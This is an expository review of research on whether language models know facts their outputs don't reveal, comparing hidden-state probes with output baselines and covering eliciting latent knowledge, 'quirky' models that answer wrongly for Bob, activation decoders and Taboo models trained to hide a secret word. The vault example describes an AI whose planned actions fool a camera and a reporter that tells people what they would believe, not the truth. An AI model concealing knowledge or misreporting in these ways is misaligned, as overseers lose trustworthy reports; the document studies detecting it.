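A language model can fail to state a fact because it never linked the fact to the question, as with the memorised biographies. It can also have the fact in its hidden states and still give another answer. In that case, a probe on the hidden states should do better than the model's own answers. Many studies report this result but disagree about how much better the probe does, mostly because they compare it with different baselines. The model's answer is a word or phrase, but the model generates it from scores for every possible next token. These scores can favour the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one, in which case someone who can see them could find the fact without looking at the hidden states.

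### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a measure that treats hidden states and outputs in the same way. It starts with a question, one or more correct answers and several plausible wrong ones. Any method that scores answers then gets a grade, K, which is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

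K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs).

Here q is the question, a is a correct answer, ã is a wrong one and S is the scoring method. Random scores give a K of about 0.5, and K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some scoring method based on its hidden states has a clearly higher average K than every method based on its output probabilities.

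Three of the scores use the model's outputs. The first is the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when it is given the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The hidden-state score comes from a linear probe that estimates whether an answer is correct.

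One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
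| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. When answers are ranked by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" is above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so K is 3/8. When they are ranked by P(True), "Volvo Buses" is above three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" is above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1. It gives every answer a probability below one half, so it would reject them all if used as a yes-or-no classifier with that cutoff, but K depends only on the order.

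The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had another language model grade them. They added the reference answer when it was not among the samples, which happened for 64% of questions on average. The people and things in the probe's training questions did not appear in the test questions, so the probe could not have memorised the answers.

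For every model and every kind of question, the probe had a higher average K than any of the three output scores. Compared with the best output score, its K was 14% higher for Llama, 48% higher for Mistral and 57% higher for Gemma, an average of 40%. These differences are relative, so 40% could mean a rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which output score the probe is compared with. P(True) was the best of the three in every case, and without it Llama's gap would have been much larger. The researchers' choice of answers also biases the comparison against generation probability, because the wrong answers were sampled from the model, while the right one was often an answer it had never produced. P(True) avoids this bias, so it is a fairer comparison, but it relies on one untrained prompt, whereas the probe was trained on labelled answers.

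### Right answers that the model never produces

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A random ranking would also sometimes put the correct answer first, so the share that reflects knowledge is probably somewhat below 9%.

Such answers limit the gain from sampling many answers and picking the best. The models' default answers were correct for 21.2% of questions. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

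Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue. It also resembles the results of Calderon and colleagues, in which models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when they could choose from a list. But a model's output can show that it recognises an answer it would never generate. "Volvo Buses" did not appear once in 1,000 samples, yet its P(True) was 0.980.

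### Error detectors that don't transfer

Many researchers instead train a probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones across questions. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier error detectors by reading the hidden states at the exact words of the answer, such as "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France. Their probes worked on new tasks only if those tasks needed similar skills. For example, a probe trained on recalling facts can work on other factual questions but fail on a different kind of task.

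Orgad and colleagues concluded that these models may have no universal signal of truth. Detecting errors would then require labelled answers for each kind of task. A detector's failure to transfer to other tasks could also mean that it relies on something that merely accompanies errors in one task.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The hidden states for one kind of false answer largely overlapped with those for correct answers, so standard detectors missed these errors. The hidden states for another kind formed separate clusters and were easy to detect. Servedio et al. (2025) add that earlier studies often used artificial statements, so their results may not apply to the errors models make in their own text.

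How well a probe transfers to a different set of questions also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested probes on three sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, a probe trained on one set kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing when applied to another. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, most of the advantage disappeared.

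### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) present the strongest challenge to claims of hidden knowledge. They gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from valid ones by a single change, such as an added "not" or a swapped name. The smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

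A linear probe on one of the model's middle layers distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance. The problems had 30 different logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure that was not in its training data.

The output margin between YES and NO had an AUC of 0.887 without any training, so most of what the probe had found was already in the output.

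The model's accuracy was still only 50% because it outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose the margins are 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions and 2 and 1 for two invalid ones. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but the model outputs YES for all four. If it output YES only for margins above 3, it would get all four right. In Qwen3-0.6B, every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

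Villuri and colleagues corrected this by changing only the threshold. They fitted a new one on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining structure, and repeated this for each structure. The new threshold was about 2.9, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same accuracy without labels by placing the threshold at the median margin, because they knew that half the conclusions were valid.

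Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin moved almost to zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the order of the conclusions changed much less. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90%, which suggests that reasoning adds computation rather than just moving the threshold. The version of the model that wasn't trained to follow instructions was also biased toward YES, so that training did not create the bias.

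In larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

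The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing a probe with these answers alone would have shown a large accuracy gap unrelated to hidden knowledge.

The small advantage that remains still has some value, since the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged. But the probe's verdicts don't depend only on logic. Without the premises in the prompt, a probe on the smallest model still reached an AUC of 0.817, presumably because some of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion had the same words in different roles, raising the AUC from 0.592 to 0.915.

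### Misplaced thresholds and missing verdicts

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the output margin with a probe helps explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | Output margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Informative | Informative | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Verdict that the output misses | Near chance | Informative | Access to the hidden states |
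| No verdict | Near chance | Near chance | No readout |

Qwen3-0.6B's answers to the logic problems mostly reflect a misplaced threshold. To look for the other cases, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another puzzle, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. Qwen3-0.6B again said YES every time.

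With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so the model had apparently not worked out the answer, though a more powerful probe than this linear one might still find something. With two or three moves, where the model could partly solve the task, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This advantage of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic problems, and it is the closest the study came to finding a verdict in the internal states that the output does not reveal.

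Some results fit none of the three cases. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC near zero is as informative as one near 1, because reversing the margin's sign would separate valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly. The output still contained the verdict, but the model had confused the labels, and changing the threshold could not fix that.

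Misplaced thresholds can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. Their P(True) score is also similar to an output margin, so they already compared the probe with the kind of output that Villuri and colleagues recommend. A better output score might still have narrowed the gap. In the Volvo example, P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Probabilities close to 1 are squeezed together, so the margin between the underlying scores might have separated the two answers.

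### What the visible text already gives away

Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions. Probes of the hidden states appeared to predict which conclusions were correct, but ten simple features of the visible answer, such as length and completeness, often predicted correctness better. For the 4B model under strict grading, these features had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The models usually failed by writing fragments or unfinished conclusions, which a reader could see without a probe.

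The grading method can also create an apparent signal. Villuri and colleagues first counted a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the expected one. Such labels depend partly on the answer's visible form, so a probe can predict them by detecting that form in the hidden states. The apparent signal persisted when they tested the probe on new kinds of problem. When two language models graded the conclusions more strictly, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the answer-text baseline then outperformed the probe.

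This criticism is weaker against the study by Gekhman and colleagues. The answers were short names, and the researchers compared only answers to the same question, so a probe could not succeed by recognising hard questions. A baseline given only the names would help rule out the possibility that the probe relied on clues in how they are written, particularly where the researchers added the right answer by hand.

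Question difficulty matters more when a probe predicts success across different questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.758. Predictions based on the model's confidence in the tokens it had written had an AUC of only 0.515. On a second set of questions, however, confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

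Kirin then compared pairs of answers to the same question, so that question difficulty could not help the probe. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means that much of the information was in the visible text.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. On standard tests, the model's own states predicted this no better than the other model's, possibly because models tend to get the same questions right, which could hide any knowledge that only one of them has.

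Kazei's results suggest that some models have knowledge that their answers don't reveal. On two sets of trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B's hidden state before it answered predicted whether the answer would be correct 21 to 25 percentage points better than features of the question did. This advantage was 5.7 times that of Qwen3-1.7B on one set and 2.2 times on the other. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened this signal. However, Kazei's baselines used only the question, so the results don't show how much of the signal is also present in Llama's output probabilities.

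### Two ways to read a multiple-choice answer

The size of the gap can also depend on how researchers read a multiple-choice answer from the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest in that direction. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 48% to 80%. They concluded that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output reflects.

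The baseline of 48% came from cloze scoring. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains how this method differs from lettered scoring. In cloze scoring, the evaluator adds each option to the question separately and calculates how probable its words are under the model. The options never appear together in the prompt, and an option can score badly just because its wording is unusual. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the most probable letter.

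The gains over cloze scoring may therefore come partly from a weak baseline. They don't establish that the models knew answers they couldn't give.

The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 29% to 80%. The hidden states may contain information that the output misses, or the direction might distinguish cautious from confident wording, which would help on this test because its confident answers are often false. A direction learned from science questions helped much less on TruthfulQA than one learned from TruthfulQA itself. Comparing these results with results from the text of the options alone would help to decide between the two explanations.

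Software errors can also make an output baseline look worse than it is. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that the default P(True) score in lm-polygraph, a library for measuring models' confidence, reads the probability of "True" at a point where the model usually writes something else. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, the score's AUC was 0.185, far worse than guessing. A corrected score ranked answers much better. Researchers who compared a probe with the faulty score could mistake the effect of a programming error for hidden knowledge.

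### Evidence from larger models

Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. They are much smaller and weaker than today's leading models, whose hidden states outside researchers usually can't read. The evidence on larger open models is mixed, and most of it compares probes with the models' written answers.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-32B, using 200 sampled answers per question instead of 1,000. The probe's K was 12.5% higher than the best output score's. This is close to the 14% gap for Llama 3 8B, so model family may matter more than size.

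*Revealing economic facts* (2025) tested language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on economic statistics. A linear model trained on their hidden states and a few dozen correct values often estimated the statistics better than their written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for all the language models, including one that reasons at length before answering. But the probabilities a language model gives to numbers it didn't write might contain a better estimate, so this comparison can't show that the full output lacks the information.

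Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a larger gap that does not shrink as models get larger. They tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions about imaginary situations that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe of the models' internal states was right at least about 97% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time.

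The probe may have had an easier task than the models. Ding and Zhang trained it on pairs of questions that swap cause and effect, such as "Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?". They acknowledge that its labels were partly confounded with question format, so the probe could have learned which way round each question was. They base their claim on more carefully controlled questions. On the main set of these, both the probe and the models' answers were right every time for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral 7B. The controlled test therefore shows that the probe can work without the confound, but it doesn't reproduce the gap between the probe and the answers.

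The models could also give the right answer when Ding and Zhang asked differently. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 99% of the time when they gave it the two causal directions as lettered options, compared with 26% when they asked whether one thing caused the other. Ding and Zhang did not report how well the margin between Yes and No separated right from wrong answers, so we can't tell how much a new threshold would have helped.

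They also tried to change wrong answers by replacing the model's hidden state after its last layer with the state from another question. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% for a randomly chosen state. But only the output step follows the last layer, so the replacement largely gives the model the other question's answer. The result doesn't show that the model had the right answer to the original question and failed to use it.

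In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 31 billion parameters on maths problems, many of which had no solution. One probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.87. Another predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable, with AUCs from 0.83 to 0.94. The second probe's readings differed more than the first's between cases where models invented solutions to unsolvable problems and cases where they honestly refused.

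Hints that a problem might be unsolvable also mainly affected the second probe. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, one such hint changed only the second probe's prediction on 35% of unsolvable problems, and only the first probe's on 7%. This fits the idea that a model can recognise that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. But both probes read the model's states while it was writing its response, so they could pick up clues from what it had already written. Comparing the probes with the response text and the model's output scores would help to separate unstated recognition from these clues.

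### What the full output leaves out

A linear probe on a model's final hidden state can't have an advantage over the full set of next-token scores if those scores together cover every direction of that state, as they can in Llama 3.1 8B. A suitable linear rule can then recover from the scores anything the probe can read from the state. A probe can do better only by reading an earlier layer or the states at another point in the text, which may hold information that hasn't reached the final state in a usable form.

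Researchers usually compare probes with far less than the full list of scores. They may use only the scores of the answer options, which can omit a lot of information. In one of Peng and Nuchged's speech models, for example, the four option scores lacked most of the emotion information that a probe could read, though the full list may have contained it.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It combines output information into one baseline for detecting errors, then measures what the hidden states add. When the task was to detect identifiers that don't exist in a knowledge base, the hidden states raised the AUC by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. These gains were small partly because the baseline was already nearly perfect. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. All four gains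 were statistically significant.

In models not trained to answer falsely, the gaps that remain with a strong output baseline are therefore mostly small. They are below 0.08 in AUC for the logic problems and error detection, and about 0.12 for the short grid puzzles. The very large gaps come from comparisons that use a single written answer, a badly placed threshold or cloze scoring.

The main candidate for a larger gap is the one that Gekhman and colleagues measured in factual recall. It remains when the probe is compared with P(True), and changing the threshold could not remove it. But they tested only three output scores, none of which was fitted to labelled answers as the probe was. A fairer test would train a rule on the output scores from several prompts, using the same labelled answers as the probe. If the probe still ranked answers much better, that would be strong evidence that the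 models hold facts that their outputs don't reveal.

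## Training a new readout to report what a model knows

Researchers can compare a probe with a model's answers only when they know the right answers. But a readout would be most useful for facts that nobody can check otherwise. Researchers would then have to train it on questions that people can answer and rely on it for questions that they can't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem and explains why labels alone may not solve it.

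### A second head on a prediction model

Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and fool the camera, so the predicted footage would still show a diamond.

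The predictor probably has to represent the tampering to predict that footage correctly, because the tampering produces what it shows. The theft is then an intermediate fact, since nobody could recover it from the footage.

The obvious remedy is to add a second head to the predictor's shared representation. Christiano and colleagues call this head the reporter, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People label scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and the reporter learns from those labels. If the representation already contains the answer in a simple form, the reporter should need few labels, as learning theory predicts for a new head. The hope is that it will also answer correctly about scenes too complicated for people to follow.

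But two different heads fit the labels. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in the room, the translator might search those points for the diamond. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. In simple scenes, people's beliefs are correct, so the two heads give the same answers.

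### Two heads that fit the same 200 labels

Suppose people label 200 simple scenes. Let d be 1 if the predictor represents the diamond as present and −1 if it represents it as gone. Let s be 1 if a person watching the footage would think the diamond is present, and −1 otherwise. In all 200 scenes, d and s are equal. The reporter must then classify 100 complicated scenes, and in ten of them a thief has taken the diamond and made the footage look as if it is still there.

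| Scenes | d and s | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 simple scenes with labels | Equal | 200 right | 200 right |
| 90 complicated scenes without tampering | Equal | 90 right | 90 right |
| 10 complicated scenes with tampering | Opposite | 10 right | 0 right |

The human simulator is right about 90% of the complicated scenes, but it fails on exactly those for which someone would want a reporter.

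More labels of the same kind don't help, because both heads would also fit 20,000 simple scenes perfectly. A tighter statistical guarantee doesn't help either. If a head chosen in advance makes no errors on m random scenes, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on scenes of that kind is at most about 3/m, which is 1.5% for 200 labels and 0.015% for 20,000. This guarantee holds for both heads, since neither makes errors on simple scenes, but it doesn't cover scenes with hidden tampering.

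Labels for the complicated scenes could make the problem worse. If people label them by watching the footage, they will mark the diamond as present in all ten scenes with tampering. The human simulator then matches all 300 labels and the direct translator only 290, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake by the labellers favours the simulator in this way.

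When both heads fit the labels, the choice between them depends on how the shared representation stores the two facts. Suppose it stores d and s as separate numbers, and the reporter answers "present" when a·d + b·s is positive. In the labelled scenes d equals s, so the score is (a + b)·d, and any a and b with a positive sum fit the labels. In a scene with tampering, d is −1 and s is 1, so the score is b − a, and the reporter is right only if a is larger than b.

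If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally, and the score for a scene with tampering stays at zero. If the representation instead stores the human belief as 2 or −2 rather than 1 or −1, the weight on that belief grows twice as fast. With weights of 1 on the diamond's location and 2 on the belief, the score for a scene with tampering is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and the reporter outputs "present". If the representation stored the diamond's location at the larger scale, the same labels would produce a reporter that outputs "gone". Training therefore favours the feature stored at the larger scale, whether or not it is the true one.

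### Better labels and penalties

Christiano and colleagues examine possible solutions through a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a case in which it fails. They reject a method if it has a single plausible failure, because they want one that works however capable the predictor becomes. A rejected method is therefore not guaranteed to work, but it might still work in most cases.

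One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what happened, so the labels are correct even where an observer would be wrong. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer no longer fits the labels. But a reporter could imitate an observer who checks for every trick that a person might invent, and it would then miss only tricks that people can't understand.

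The operator could get help from AI assistants that explain new science. However, training a network to predict footage may take fewer resources than training assistants to discover and explain some of the same knowledge, so the predictor could still use tricks that the operator doesn't understand. People might instead adopt the predictor's concepts, but these may include nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief".

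Another approach is to keep the same labels and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor could be more complex |
| Long computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training scenes may be cheap to imitate |
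| Use of the predictor's last steps | The predictor may represent the theft before it computes the footage | It may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Compatibility with many predictors | The simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | The simulator could recognise the intended predictor and answer nonsense for the others |

The third failure could happen if a thief first makes the camera show a diamond permanently and later decides whether to steal it. Once the predictor represents the change to the camera, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that gains by answering early could use that predicted belief instead of waiting for the prediction of whether the diamond is stolen. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting computation, because they can't rule out a set of training scenes on which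 translation would be faster.

### Logical consistency instead of labels

If people's labels cause the trouble, one could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a language model yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?", each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then subtracted the average hidden state for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't simply detect the answer word.

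A linear probe followed by a sigmoid turns the two states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy in testing.

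Across five language models and ten datasets, the consistency probe was right 71.2% of the time and the models' own answers 62.8%. When the researchers moved the answer threshold so that the models gave each answer equally often, the models' accuracy rose to 67.2%, which closed about half of the gap. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained much more information about the correct answers than the consistency probe extracted.

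Burns and colleagues came closest to separating knowledge from output when they tested misleading prompts, which put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to still represent the true answers when it gave false ones, although the prompt's unusual form may have caused the drop, since the researchers saw a similar effect with correctly answered questions.

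Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency test doesn't single out truth. A probe for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect probe for truth.

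The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could read every such property from the hidden states, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used prompts about whether a film review was positive, and randomly added the word "Banana" to half of them and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many probes instead identified the added word every time, and whether a probe did so depended on its random starting weights.

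In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was positive or negative at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word she used matched the answer at the end of the prompt. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text but explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes then predicted her wrong answer for texts about companies but usually classified other topics correctly.

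A probe that predicts Alice's opinion is a kind of human simulator, even though it was found without human labels. Her opinions pass the test because they are as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same weakness, because representing what each person believes helps a model predict text by many people. Burns had suggested that few enough features would pass such tests for people to examine each one, but Farquhar and colleagues think there would be too many.

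Their results suggest that these methods find whatever differs most between the two versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same hidden assumption, that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the effect of "Yes" and "No" is removed. Burns and colleagues' comparison fits this account. When they ignored consistency and used the direction in which the paired states differed most, accuracy was 70.1%, almost the same as before.

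### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Probes trained with labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but those labels were correct and covered the same kinds of prompts as the test. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested what happens when correct labels are available only for easy questions and truthful answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

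The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name, where the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to read either one. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name, where the two differ, to see which one each probe had learned to read.

They measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(AUC of the probe − lower AUC) / (upper AUC − lower AUC).

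The upper AUC comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the lower one from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in his prompts. A score of 100% would mean the readout works as well for Bob as for Alice. The best method, which used labels and both the "true" and "false" versions of each question, scored 89%.

In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a lower value of 0.53 and an upper value of 0.87. So labels for easy questions were often enough for a probe to track the truth on hard ones, even where the model gave false answers.

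Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on its training distribution as the best layer's probe. Choosing an early layer worked in these experiments, and it resembles the proposal to penalise reporters that rely on the predictor's last steps.

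Burns and colleagues' consistency method recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions when trained only on Alice's easy examples. Its main attraction is that it can also learn from unlabeled examples, including hard ones. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples, it recovered 15%.

They also tried to detect unreliable answers without identifying the correct ones. For each question, they collected the outputs of probes at every layer and measured how unusual the pattern was compared with Alice's easy questions. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. The detectors did worst on datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers, so they were probably not just detecting Bob's name.

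These results are encouraging, but the models had general knowledge before they learned Bob's errors, and those errors followed simple rules. The truth survived even when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of only a small set of added ones, with average recovery across methods falling only from 56% to 53%. A bigger difference from the vault is that the wrong readout here follows the model's output rather than a person's belief. Alice's prompts in this experiment did not make a mistaken observer's belief as prominent as the film reviews made Alice's opinion.

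### Decoders that answer in words

A linear probe predicts only the property that its training labels define. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, called the decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations, so that new questions would not require new probes. The decoder starts as a copy of the model whose activations it reads. In one training example, the original model receives an instruction to behave like a pirate and a question about the colour of the sky. The researchers copy its activations from a middle layer into the decoder, add a question such as "How will the assistant speak?", and train the decoder to answer "Like a pirate".

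If the copied activations included those for the instruction, the decoder could read the instruction's words from them. In part of the training data, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the activations for the text after the instruction, which retain some of the instruction's effect. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the full training set of 16,732 examples.

They then gave the decoder activations for the names of people and things, and asked it about facts that the text didn't mention, such as a country's currency. On average, it was 32 percentage points more accurate than linear probes. For currencies, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 18% for the probes. But the decoder is itself a language model, whose weights encode which country uses which currency. If the activations reveal only that the text is about Italy, the decoder can still answer "euro". The test therefore shows that the activations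 identify the country, but they may not contain the currency.

Powerful probes usually have this problem, but it is worse here because the decoder brings its own knowledge as well as its own computation. A test with hidden roles partly avoids it. Pan and colleagues told a model to act as one of 25 scientists and gave the decoder only the activations for the user's messages. GPT-4 received the whole conversation except the instruction. When GPT-4 matched the decoder's descriptions to names, the two together identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 alone. In one conversation, the visible text fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, so general knowledge about scientists would not have been enough to tell which one the instruction named, but the decoder's answer pointed to Shannon.

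Pan and colleagues warn that training could teach the decoder to invent answers. The training questions and answers describe what the instruction should make the model do, but nobody knows whether the activations contain all of that information. When some of it is missing, training still rewards the decoder for a good guess.

### Models with a secret word

To grade a readout, researchers need models that hold facts the researchers know but the models don't state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based such models on the party game Taboo. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a different secret word, such as "smile", without ever saying it or confirming a correct guess. A model's secret word never appeared in its training conversations, so the model had to infer it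 from the hints, much as the models in *Connecting the Dots* inferred a city from distances.

The models never revealed the secret word when the researchers asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues then used the "logit lens", which applies the output matrix W to an earlier layer to see which words score highest there. This found the word at least once for 35% of the models with one guess for each of ten prompts, and for 75% with five guesses per prompt.

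However, another language model that read only the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. The secret is therefore close to a joint fact. Finding it in the activations shows that a readout works, but not that the readout found anything the outputs don't reveal.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, applied a more broadly trained decoder to a later set of secret-word models. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no classification tasks and a task in which the decoder predicts the text before or after a group of activations. This last task needs no human labels, so it can use any text. The full mixture had about a million examples. To insert an activation v at a position where the decoder's own activation is h, they used

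h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The inserted part therefore has the same length as h, whatever layer or model it comes from.

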